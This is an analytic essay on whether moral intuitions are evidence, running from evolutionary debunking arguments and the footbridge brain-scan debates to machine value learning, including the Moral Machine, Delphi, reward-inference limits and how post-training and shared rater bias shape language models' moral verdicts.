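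Street thinks the rival is the better scientific explanation for three reasons. It is simpler, because it does not need any moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator helps people avoid injury, but an independent moral truth cannot injure anyone, so it is unclear why noticing one would help them survive. And the rival explains more, including tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. That tendency would have directed people's help towards relatives and those likely to return it. A defender of the tracking account can hardly explain it by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

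Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking fail. David Enoch proposed in 2010 that moral beliefs could match the moral truth even if our ancestors never perceived it. On his account, selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, and survival is generally good, so these beliefs tend to be true. This would explain the match, but we would probably believe that survival is good whether or not it was. Darwin's bee-women could use the same argument to conclude that killing their brothers is right because it helps the hive.

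Street's conclusion about the first option is also stronger than her argument supports. She says that if there is no relation, most of our value judgements are probably false, because there are so many possible judgements that we would have needed great luck to hit on the true ones. Her examples include the idea that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and her estimate requires us to take such ideas as seriously as the idea that cruelty is wrong. Someone who assumed nothing about morality could not tell whether evolution had pushed us towards the truth or away from it. He would have no reason to trust our intuitions, which is a serious problem, but he would not have shown that most of them are false.

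Street's solution is to give up realism. If moral truth depends on what people would value after reflection, it is no coincidence that their values are often close to it, and their intuitions can be good evidence. But on this view, the bee-women may have a duty to kill their brothers, provided that they would still think so after reflection. The dilemma therefore makes it harder to combine trust in conscience with the belief that right and wrong are independent of us, but it does not show that people should distrust their consciences.

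### Brain scans and the footbridge

Other philosophers have used the origins of intuitions against only some moral judgements. Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) discusses why most people would divert the trolley in the switch case but would not push the man in the footbridge case. Philosophers had looked for a principle that justified the difference, and one suggestion was that pushing the man uses him as a means. But in a third version, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley also uses him as a means, yet most people accept it.

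Peter Singer thought philosophers might do better to stop looking for a justification and accept a psychological explanation from Joshua Greene. Greene suggested that the idea of pushing someone to his death produces a strong emotional reaction, whereas the idea of throwing a switch does not, so people facing the switch try to minimise harm. More generally, he thought that emotion produces *deontological* judgements, such as the judgement that it is wrong to push the man even though more people would live. He thought cooler reasoning produces the judgements that utilitarians would make.

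Greene and his colleagues tested this by scanning people's brains, in experiments that Berker (2009) describes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. In the first, nine people read 14 "personal" moral dilemmas, 19 "impersonal" ones and 20 choices with no moral content, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester, and judged whether each proposed act was appropriate. A dilemma counted as personal if the act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto them. The second experiment used 22 personal dilemmas and nine other people. A later study added 32 more people.

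Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. In personal dilemmas, people who approved of the harmful act seemed to take longer to answer than those who disapproved, an average of 6.8 seconds versus 5.0. Greene's team took this to mean that those who approved had first had to overcome a feeling.

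Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of our history, people could be violent only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate reaction to such violence. Throwing a railway switch resembles nothing in our ancestors' lives. Singer thought it morally irrelevant whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene argued that deontological philosophers mostly invent justifications for reactions of this sort.

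Singer thought evolution could discredit some intuitions, but he doubted that it could discredit the belief that five deaths are worse than one. Selection operates mainly among individuals and small groups, so it would not have given people a general concern for strangers. He suggested that the belief is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's.

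### Why Berker thinks the scans are irrelevant

Selim Berker found several weaknesses in the data. Some of the cases were hardly dilemmas. In one, an architect wonders whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly rejected such acts, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. When Greene and his colleagues later left these cases out, they found no reliable difference in timing. This matters for Singer's argument, because he had cited the longer times of people who would push the man as evidence that their reasoning had overcome feeling.

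The scans did not separate the two kinds of judgement cleanly either. One area associated with emotion was more active when people gave *utilitarian* answers to personal dilemmas. The classification of the dilemmas was also doubtful. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to assess them, and a majority saw a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas. Berker still thought something like Greene's hypothesis might be true. His main objection is that even then it would not tell us which judgements to trust.

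He considers several arguments from the scans to that conclusion. One is that emotion is less reliable than reasoning, but Hutcheson would have denied this, and brain scans don't show that he was wrong. Another is that emotional reactions are quick shortcuts that often mislead people. Psychologists know that some shortcuts mislead people about probability because they know the correct answers, but in ethics the correct answers are what people dispute. A third is that deontological intuitions evolved, but utilitarian intuitions presumably evolved too.

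Berker thinks Greene and Singer have a better argument, which is that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal, that this is morally irrelevant, and that people should therefore discount those intuitions. But the claim about relevance is itself a moral intuition. Once someone accepts it, it no longer matters whether the reaction to personal harm is emotional or where in the brain it occurs. A deontologist can likewise say that utilitarian judgements ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the six people on the tracks and the bridge have separate lives. To show how little a brain scan can prove, Berker imagines that the same part of the brain is active when people make a certain logical mistake and when they judge infanticide to be wrong, a finding that wouldn't persuade anyone that infanticide is acceptable.

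He is right about the scans, but other experiments may still matter. People are poor judges of what their own intuitions respond to, and experiments can help find out. Only then can anyone ask whether those factors are morally relevant. In a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. Few deontologists would say that using muscle power makes so much moral difference. Greene relied on this kind of reasoning in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), and it resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from order effects. However, Berker points out that people in the 2009 study were also more likely to condemn the plan if they did not believe it was certain to save the five, and that doubt is morally relevant.

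In the 2014 paper Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions work well in situations that evolution, culture or experience has prepared them for, but it would take a miracle for them to work well on unfamiliar problems. This makes sense in terms of the two rates. Pushing people off bridges is nearly always wrong, so in ordinary life our horror at it may be excellent evidence that it is wrong. In invented cases where pushing someone saves five others, the same horror might appear equally often whether or not the act was wrong.

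But this does not discredit deontological judgements as a group. The clerk's reluctance to deceive her customer is also deontological, if she would still feel it when the deception did more good than harm. Deceiving someone who trusts you is a very familiar situation, so Greene's distinction gives her reason to distrust her reactions to strange cases, but much less reason to distrust this one.

### How far the argument spreads

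Kahane doubts that anyone can limit the argument to the judgements they want to discredit. If evolution does not track moral truth, every moral belief that evolution explains is open to doubt. Evolution explains why people are reluctant to push strangers off bridges, but it explains at least as well why they think that pain is bad and that their own survival matters. Without the belief that pain is bad, utilitarians would have no reason to minimise suffering. Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will require a radical revision of what we value.

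Philosophers have used arguments about the origins of intuitions to challenge different beliefs. Roger Crisp thinks we should be most confident that it is rational to care about our own interests. Kahane counters with a point made by Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter: animals that care most about themselves leave more offspring, so evolution would have encouraged us to think this whether or not it was true.

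Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution does not discredit the principle of equal concern for everyone's good, because this principle has no obvious evolutionary explanation, whereas selfishness and favouritism do. Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the principle requires people to promote everyone's good but does not specify what is good. To apply it, they also need beliefs such as that suffering is bad. If the principle's supporters can defend those beliefs despite their evolutionary origins, their opponents may be able to defend favouritism in the same way.

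A utilitarian could say she knows pain is bad because she has felt it, which is reasonable and probably the best answer she has. But a father might say he knows his daughter has a special claim on him because he has held her, and it is not obvious why the utilitarian should trust the first kind of experience and dismiss the second.

Some realists go further and say that the argument undermines itself, because evolution has also influenced the beliefs about good evidence that people rely on. But ancestors who drew bad conclusions from a predator's footprints were likely to be eaten, so selection would have favoured reasonably accurate beliefs about such things. Street asks why it would have favoured accurate beliefs about right and wrong.

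The first premise of Kahane's schema is as open to doubt as the second. Kahane calls the evolutionary version of it extremely ambitious, because it requires that the off-track cause leave no role for any process that tracks the truth. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but not why Roman fathers could abandon infants with a clear conscience and most parents today could not, since people's genes have hardly changed in two thousand years. To discredit the modern view, a debunker would need to examine the arguments and experiences that changed people's minds, as well as the upbringing that passed the change on.

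### What seems true and what is self-evident

Debunking arguments usually assume that people start with some confidence in their intuitions and then learn something that should reduce it. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), Michael Huemer defends that initial confidence with the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. The principle covers memory, eyesight and mathematics as well as morality. Huemer argues that people who reject it do so because their own arguments seem right to them, so they are relying on it too.

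Reid had answered Burnet in much the same way. The man with the letters may assume that wrong acts are more likely than other acts to strike him as wrong, until someone gives him a reason to think otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the debunker but still leaves room for debunking, some of which Huemer welcomes. Kahane quotes him as saying that sociobiology can help people identify evolved biases and correct for them.

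Huemer's argument shows that everyone has to trust some appearances, but not that they have to trust every kind. Someone could trust what seems true in logic and perception but not in morality, perhaps because people agree less about morality. His principle would also give even Huck some justification for thinking that he ought to report Jim, because that seemed true to him. Huemer can accept this, since a justified belief may be false, but it means that having some justification falls well short of having knowledge.

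Robert Audi offers a different defence in *The Good in the Right* (2004), which develops Ross's theory. He defines a self-evident proposition as a truth that a person is justified in believing if she adequately understands it, and that she knows if she believes it on that basis. She may understand it without believing it, or believe it only after long thought. This answers Locke, who argued that a moral rule cannot be self-evident if someone can sensibly ask for a reason for it. Audi thinks that people can ask for a reason, and sometimes find one, for something they could have known without it.

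If Audi is right, the origin of a belief matters less than what supports it now. A child may first believe that seven is a prime number because her teacher says so. Later she tries dividing seven by smaller numbers and sees why it must be prime, and it no longer matters whether the teacher was reliable. Someone might likewise get from evolution or her parents the idea that there is some reason to keep promises, and later see that it is true by thinking about what a promise is. Kahane's schema allows for this, because he accepts that good reasons can sustain a belief that began in some other way.

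It is hard to tell adequate understanding from mere familiarity. Philip the Chancellor had presumably thought hard about his principle that false claimants to divinity deserve death, and he would have said he understood it. Audi can reply that the principle was false and therefore not self-evident, but that reply could not have helped Philip discover his mistake. Audi's self-evidence, like Ross's certainty, belongs to general principles, so it would not settle whether to push the man off the footbridge.

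### Disagreement

Disagreement gives people a reason to doubt their intuitions even if they know nothing about where those intuitions came from. Sidgwick already treated disagreement as such a reason in his fourth condition for self-evidence, and the same reasoning applies to intuitions about particular cases.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) measured such disagreement in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. Participants answered the switch, loop and footbridge cases in ten languages. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch case, less often in the loop case and least often in the footbridge case. The averages across countries were about 81, 72 and 51 per cent, but the figures varied considerably between countries. The participants were online volunteers, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

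People split about evenly on the footbridge case, so about half of their answers must be wrong, whichever answer is right. This implies more error than any result from the framing experiments. But philosophers made the case famous because it is hard, so the split doesn't show that people are wrong about half of everyday moral questions.

The agreement about the order of the three cases is more encouraging for intuitionists, because people everywhere may be responding to a real moral difference. But they may instead share an evolved reaction that has nothing to do with morality, in which case 70,000 people provide little more evidence than one. Singer had already warned that universal intuitions might show only a common evolutionary heritage. The survey cannot settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers.

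Awad and colleagues also found that people were less willing to accept a sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. They suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone shows others that you are a loyal friend, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, this partly discredits the refusal, since how easily you can find new friends has no bearing on whether you may kill a stranger. But the evidence is only a correlation, and people who depend on lasting relationships might better understand what is wrong with treating a person as expendable.

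How much one disagreement should matter depends on how often the other person would have the same reaction when an act is wrong and how often when it is permissible. Suppose the man with the letters shows them to his sister, and reading them does not strike her as wrong. If her intuitions are as reliable as his were in the first calculation, she would have this reaction in 20 per cent of wrong cases and 80 per cent of permissible ones. If she also formed hers independently, her reaction exactly cancels his, and the chance that reading the letters is wrong returns to 0.3. He has a reason to give her reaction less weight if she hopes to sell the letters to a biographer. She might discount his for a similar reason, if she thinks he is afraid of what he would learn about their mother.

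## 2018 to 2026: machines that learn values from human judgements

The man with his father's letters could compare his judgement only with his sister's. Since 2018 researchers have gathered moral judgements by the million, partly to train machines on them. Such training is a form of *value learning*, in which a machine infers what people value from their choices, ratings or moral judgements. Value learning is attractive because nobody has to write down a complete set of moral rules first. But a machine can learn about right and wrong from people's judgements only if those judgements contain some information about right and wrong.

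### What a moral verdict can teach a machine

Suppose a used-car website pays 1,000 people to read short descriptions of sales and label each seller's conduct "wrong" or "not wrong". It then trains a system on the labels until the system can predict how most people would label a new sale.

If the source view is true, the labels are evidence of right and wrong, but they contain errors, and a system that predicts them perfectly has learned the errors too. To do better than the labellers, it would need a way to tell when they are likely to be mistaken.

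If the application view is true, each label combines a principle with a belief about the facts. If a description leaves out that the seller took the cost of the repair off the price and that the buyer knew why, people will call her silence about the faulty gearbox wrong, although their principle is sound. A system that had learned the principle would change its verdict when given the missing facts, but one that had only learned to associate faulty gearboxes with the label "wrong" might not.

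If the motive view is true, the labellers' feelings only motivate them to act on beliefs they already had. A system trained on how strongly people react to each sale would learn what motivates them. The website could use the system to predict complaints, but it would have to look into where the labellers' beliefs came from to find out which sales are wrong.

Testing the system on new sales will not show which of these it has learned, because the test only compares its answers with more labels from the same kind of people.

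### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone. In one example from MIT News, the choice was between law-abiding bystanders and pedestrians who might be jaywalking, and most players spared the law-abiding. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They had collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though only 130 countries had at least 100 responses.

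Countries fell into three large clusters with different preferences, and these differences correlated with differences in institutions and culture. The researchers hoped their data would help develop "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Asking the public makes sense for that purpose, because people will not tolerate cars that outrage them for long.

The data are weaker evidence about whom a car *ought* to spare. Forty million decisions leave very little random error, but they don't remove any error that the players share. The differences between clusters also make it hard to infer the right answer from the results. A manufacturer could program its cars differently for each cluster, but then either the right answer differs between clusters or the manufacturer is only trying to get its cars accepted.

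### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, described Delphi, a system that produced verdicts on situations nobody had labelled. They evaluated it more fully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They started with an 11-billion-parameter Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Most of these workers were educated white Americans.

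Delphi's answers could change sensibly with the details. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held out of its training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a general language model, matched them 60.2 per cent of the time, or 82.8 per cent when the question came with worked examples. GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent without examples. Much stronger models have since replaced both. When trained on only a thousandth of the examples, Delphi still reached 86.9 per cent, which suggests either that a few regularities explain most of the labels or that its underlying language model had absorbed much of ordinary morality from the text it was first trained on.

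The public sent the online version of Delphi more than four million questions. According to an article for the Carnegie Council, someone asked about spending money on Christmas presents for their own children, and Delphi's answers were that $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Other visitors easily obtained racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

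The 92.8 per cent figure measures Delphi's agreement with crowdworkers, so how often Delphi was right depends on how often they were. Suppose every question has two possible answers and the crowdworkers' labels are right 80 per cent of the time. Delphi disagrees with the labels in 7.2 per cent of cases. If it is wrong in all of those cases, it is right 72.8 per cent of the time overall, and if it is right in all of them, 87.2 per cent. Delphi's true accuracy can't be calculated because nobody knows how often the crowdworkers were right.

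Delphi's developers found one way to identify mistakes. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements, and on about 6 per cent of those about rich or poor people and social classes. When the developers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, failures fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the rights people have in practice. The test was useful, but the developers could run it only by supplying a moral standard that did not come from the labels.

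Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. The crowdworkers resembled his judges in some respects, since they had nothing to gain from their verdicts and most of the cases were ordinary. But they usually judged from a phrase or a sentence, so they could not look into the facts or hear from everyone concerned. Few of their labels would qualify as considered judgements in Rawls's sense.

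Delphi's developers accept that a system like this will absorb prejudices that crowdworkers share, and they think it also needs general principles. In one experiment, a program broke a description into parts and collected verdicts on them from Delphi and from ten general rules, such as a rule against killing. It then looked for the set of verdicts that broke the fewest logical constraints. The developers intended this for unusual questions on which Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The method resembles a mechanical form of reflective equilibrium and shares its weakness, which is that verdicts and rules can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

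### Predicting verdicts and knowing what is right

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that a system like Delphi can only mimic the people who supplied its data. They compared it with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. They called it a "category error" to treat morality in the same way, because an ox's weight has a single answer that anyone can verify. They added that the average moral opinion is often just the majority's. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a system trained on their judgements could reproduce those views.

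Their example seems to count against their claim about categories. If discrimination against Roma is wrong even where most people approve of it, then the majority can be mistaken, and a moral question is more like the weight of the ox than Talat and colleagues allow. But someone could weigh the ox after the contest to check the crowd's estimate, and nobody has a comparable way to check a moral judgement.

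Talat and colleagues have a better argument, based on moral change. They think that people form and revise their ethics through debate and dissent, and that a model of past verdicts allows for neither. A system trained on the verdicts of Huck Finn's neighbours would have classed helping Jim escape slavery as theft, and it would have scored well on a test made from more of their verdicts. Developers could retrain the system as opinion changed, but its verdicts would change only after reformers had already persuaded people.

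Delphi's developers say that it describes what people think and does not prescribe what anyone should do. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat et al., 2022) replies that any system that produces moral verdicts inevitably prescribes, because a moral verdict says how things ought to be. Whether a system prescribes depends partly on how it words its output. The same model could give a verdict, such as "It's wrong", or a survey estimate, such as "About 80 per cent of American crowdworkers would call this wrong". The survey estimate would mislead fewer people and make it obvious that someone still has to decide whether the crowdworkers are right.

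The labels also mix several kinds of judgement. Delphi's answer about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", and its answer about a Mormon drinking coffee was "you shouldn't". The first concerns health and the second a religious rule. A developer who wanted to recover people's moral principles from such data would first have to separate the moral uses of "bad" and "shouldn't" from the rest.

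Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to build in specific protections, as they do with seat belts, which save lives without any moral reasoning. This is good advice for cars but harder to follow for chatbots, because people use chatbots to help them make decisions and often ask them moral questions.

### Whether disgust is a value or an error

To do better than the people it learns from, a machine has to separate what they value from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to separate the two.

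Suppose a labeller called Ines reads about an undertaker who eats his lunch beside a covered body after the family has gone home. She feels disgusted and labels it wrong. Unlike disgust from a bitter drink, hers comes from the act itself. Suppose that it decides her verdict. At least four explanations fit her label:

| What Ines counts as wrong | How she gets from that to a label |
|---|---|
| Harm, and disrespect for the dead | Accurately |
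| Harm only | Accurately, except that disgust makes her label some harmless acts wrong |
| Nothing | By habit, with a fixed label for each act |
| Exactly the acts she labels "not wrong" | By getting every label backwards |

Someone can fill in the details of each row so that it fits every other label Ines gives, so more labels would not help the machine choose between them. For example, if she labels other disgusting but harmless acts wrong, she may be making the same mistake each time, or she may really object to such acts.

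Armstrong and Mindermann call what a person values a *reward function*, *R*, and the process that turns her values into behaviour a *planner*, *p*. The result is a *policy*, π, which specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together fit her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, one planner produces π whatever the reward function is. So even a machine given the label Ines would assign to every possible act could not yet rule out any hypothesis about what she values.

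When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must generate all of Ines's labels, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. The explanation "Ines values nothing and gives these labels" adds almost nothing to that program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that disgust misleads her is probably longer, because it must also specify how strongly disgust affects her and on which subjects. A preference for simplicity would then favour the first explanation, even though nobody believes it.

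The explanation that Ines gets everything backwards is also simple. Let −*R* be the reward function *R* with its sign reversed, and let −*p* be the planner that reverses any reward function it receives and then works like *p*. The two reversals cancel, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. Describing −*p* and −*R* takes only slightly longer than describing *p* and *R*, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what she values from its exact opposite.

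Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. They also do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, although they give good reasons to think so. One reason is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so behaviour alone probably does not determine what counts as a mistake.

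Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that machines can never learn values. They note that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that did not come from observation alone, and that a machine would need some too.

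A machine's conclusions about a person's values depend on what it assumes about her errors. Many existing methods assume that people usually choose what they value most and otherwise make random errors. A machine that assumed this would take Ines's steady disapproval of disgusting acts as proof that she objects to them, because random errors would not be so regular. A machine could instead assume that her verdict is a mistake if she would withdraw it after a calm week, and then ask her again. But her second answer is only more behaviour unless the machine also assumes that she judges more accurately when she is calm. Rawls makes assumptions of this kind in his conditions on considered judgements.

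A defender of the source view might say that Ines notices disrespect for the dead through disgust, so removing its influence would remove information. A defender of the motive view would say that the disgust contains no information. Programmers who decide how to treat her disgust take a side in this dispute, whether or not they realize it. Even if they could find out what Ines really values, they would still have to ask whether she is right to value it.

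### One hundred and one judges

Pooling many people's judgements reduces error if their errors are independent, even without a theory of where the errors come from. Suppose 101 people judge whether an act is wrong, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, whatever the others say. On average, about 61 will be right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when an unusually large number of people make mistakes.

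Now suppose that the judges share a bias that affects three cases in ten and lowers each judge's chance of being right in those cases to 40 per cent. If their average accuracy is still 60 per cent, they must be right about 69 per cent of the time in the other seven cases, since 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.686 ≈ 0.6. The majority will almost always be right in those seven cases, but it will be right only about 2 per cent of the time in the three that the bias affects. Its overall accuracy is therefore:

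0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.71

The table shows how often the majority is right with different numbers of judges:

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared bias in three cases in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 71% |

With three judges, the bias hardly affects the majority's accuracy, so a small trial would probably not reveal it. With 101, it lowers that accuracy by 27 percentage points. Adding a million more judges would not help, because the majority would be right in seven cases out of ten.

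The bias does damage because the judges share it, not because of its size. If an equally strong bias affected a separate random three in ten cases for each judge, the majority of 101 would again be right about 98 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to ask people with different backgrounds, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, the narrow range of Delphi's crowdworkers is a more serious problem than their number. According to Talat and colleagues, Delphi's developers had three crowdworkers assess each verdict and went by the majority, which would raise accuracy only from 60 to 65 per cent even if the three were independent.

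The wording of a question can also create a shared bias. If 101 people read that a plan will "kill one" rather than "save five", the framing effect pushes their judgements in the same direction, and pooling those judgements doesn't remove the bias. Developers could reduce it by giving different wordings to different people.

They also could not rely on close votes to identify the biased cases. In the example, the votes are closer in the biased cases, where judges split about 60 to 40 in favour of the wrong answer, than in the others, where they split about 69 to 31 in favour of the right one. But if the bias were stronger and only 10 per cent of the judges were right in the biased cases, the largest majorities would be the mistaken ones.

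### From a slight majority to a firm preference

Chatbot developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then adjust it to favour responses that people rate highly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that this adjustment, called *post-training*, can turn a slight majority among the raters into a strong preference in the model.

In a standard method, the ideal model multiplies its original probability of giving a response by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward for the response and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose a model originally gives each of two answers half the time. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the first, it might earn a reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4. With β at 10, the odds in favour of the first answer become *e*² to 1, so the model gives it about 88 per cent of the time. With β at 20, this rises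 to about 98 per cent.

Whether this is a fault depends on the raters. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 61 to 40 should move someone from even odds to about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer, so a firm preference would be justified. If the raters share a bias, the same training gives the model a firm preference for their shared mistake, and users can't tell from its usual answers that 40 raters disagreed.

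Dierking and colleagues also trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on subjects the training did not cover. With more training, they also became worse at arguing or choosing according to the opposite view when explicitly asked to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Some extra training on recognition restored much of the ability. A model that cannot represent the other side is a poor source of objections for anyone who wants to use it to check a moral judgement.

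### Whether language models judge as people do

A machine that learns from people may also make mistakes that they do not make, or make the same ones more often. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, cite earlier studies in which language models changed their moral judgements when researchers paraphrased a question or altered its formatting. They also cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) as finding that models amplify cognitive biases. If these findings hold, a developer cannot assume that a model is at least as reliable as the people whose judgements it learned from.

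Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could achieve something good by breaking a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking the law. They then changed the case by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. To prevent wording and order from affecting the results, they asked each question in three forms and with the options in both orders, ten times each. The clerk could check her own verdict in much the same ways, though a model can answer each time without remembering its earlier answers.

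In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The added details generally made models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to the explicit benefits. By contrast, the 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas became 12 points more willing to break the rule for a family member, about 11 points after a vivid description of suffering, and 8 points when they read about the benefits.

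How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not show whether it would respond to added details as they did. One small model, OpenHermes, agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its changes of judgement followed people's fairly closely when the added detail concerned benefits or suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the originals, but its response to family ties was almost unrelated to theirs. The survey was small, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the result gives reason to doubt tests like Delphi's, because a system can match people's verdicts on a fixed list of cases without responding to the same reasons.

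It is less clear how a model *should* respond. The order of two stories does not affect whether an act is wrong, but a family tie may. Ross would say that a father has duties to his daughter that he does not have to a stranger, while Sidgwick would ask whether acting on them does the most good. Vivid descriptions are even harder to judge. The phrase "terrified screams" may add nothing to the facts, or it may make someone notice suffering she had ignored. A developer who trains a model to respond exactly as people do assumes that people respond correctly.

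According to Sauter and Schirmer, Haas and colleagues (2026) have called for tests of moral competence that reflect the range of moral and non-moral factors on which moral decisions depend. Such tests would need cases in which only one factor changes at a time, and some agreement about which factors matter. Existing benchmarks sometimes avoid the need for agreement by marking answers according to a named theory. Some tasks in the ETHICS benchmark, for example, follow a particular theory, such as utilitarianism. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 extra examples for each of several ETHICS tasks, and its predictions became more accurate than those of comparable models. One system can therefore learn to apply theories that contradict each other, so applying a theory well is not evidence that the theory is right.

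A system may also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a proposal to donate a boat so that the immigrants can go home. These models seem to have learned which words usually go with the label "wrong", and the boat proposal contains none of them. On the application view, they have learned neither a principle nor how to recognise a case it covers.

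Chen and colleagues tried to correct this by training small models to identify in turn what a statement implies someone should do, what would follow if they did it, and which moral concerns that raises. They report that these models corrected offensive or biased replies more often than models trained in other ways, including on kinds of text that were not in their training data. But other language models wrote the reasoning for the training examples, and in the tests on bias another model judged whether the corrected replies were still biased. If those models overlook the same problems, the small models would learn to overlook them too, and the tests would not detect this.
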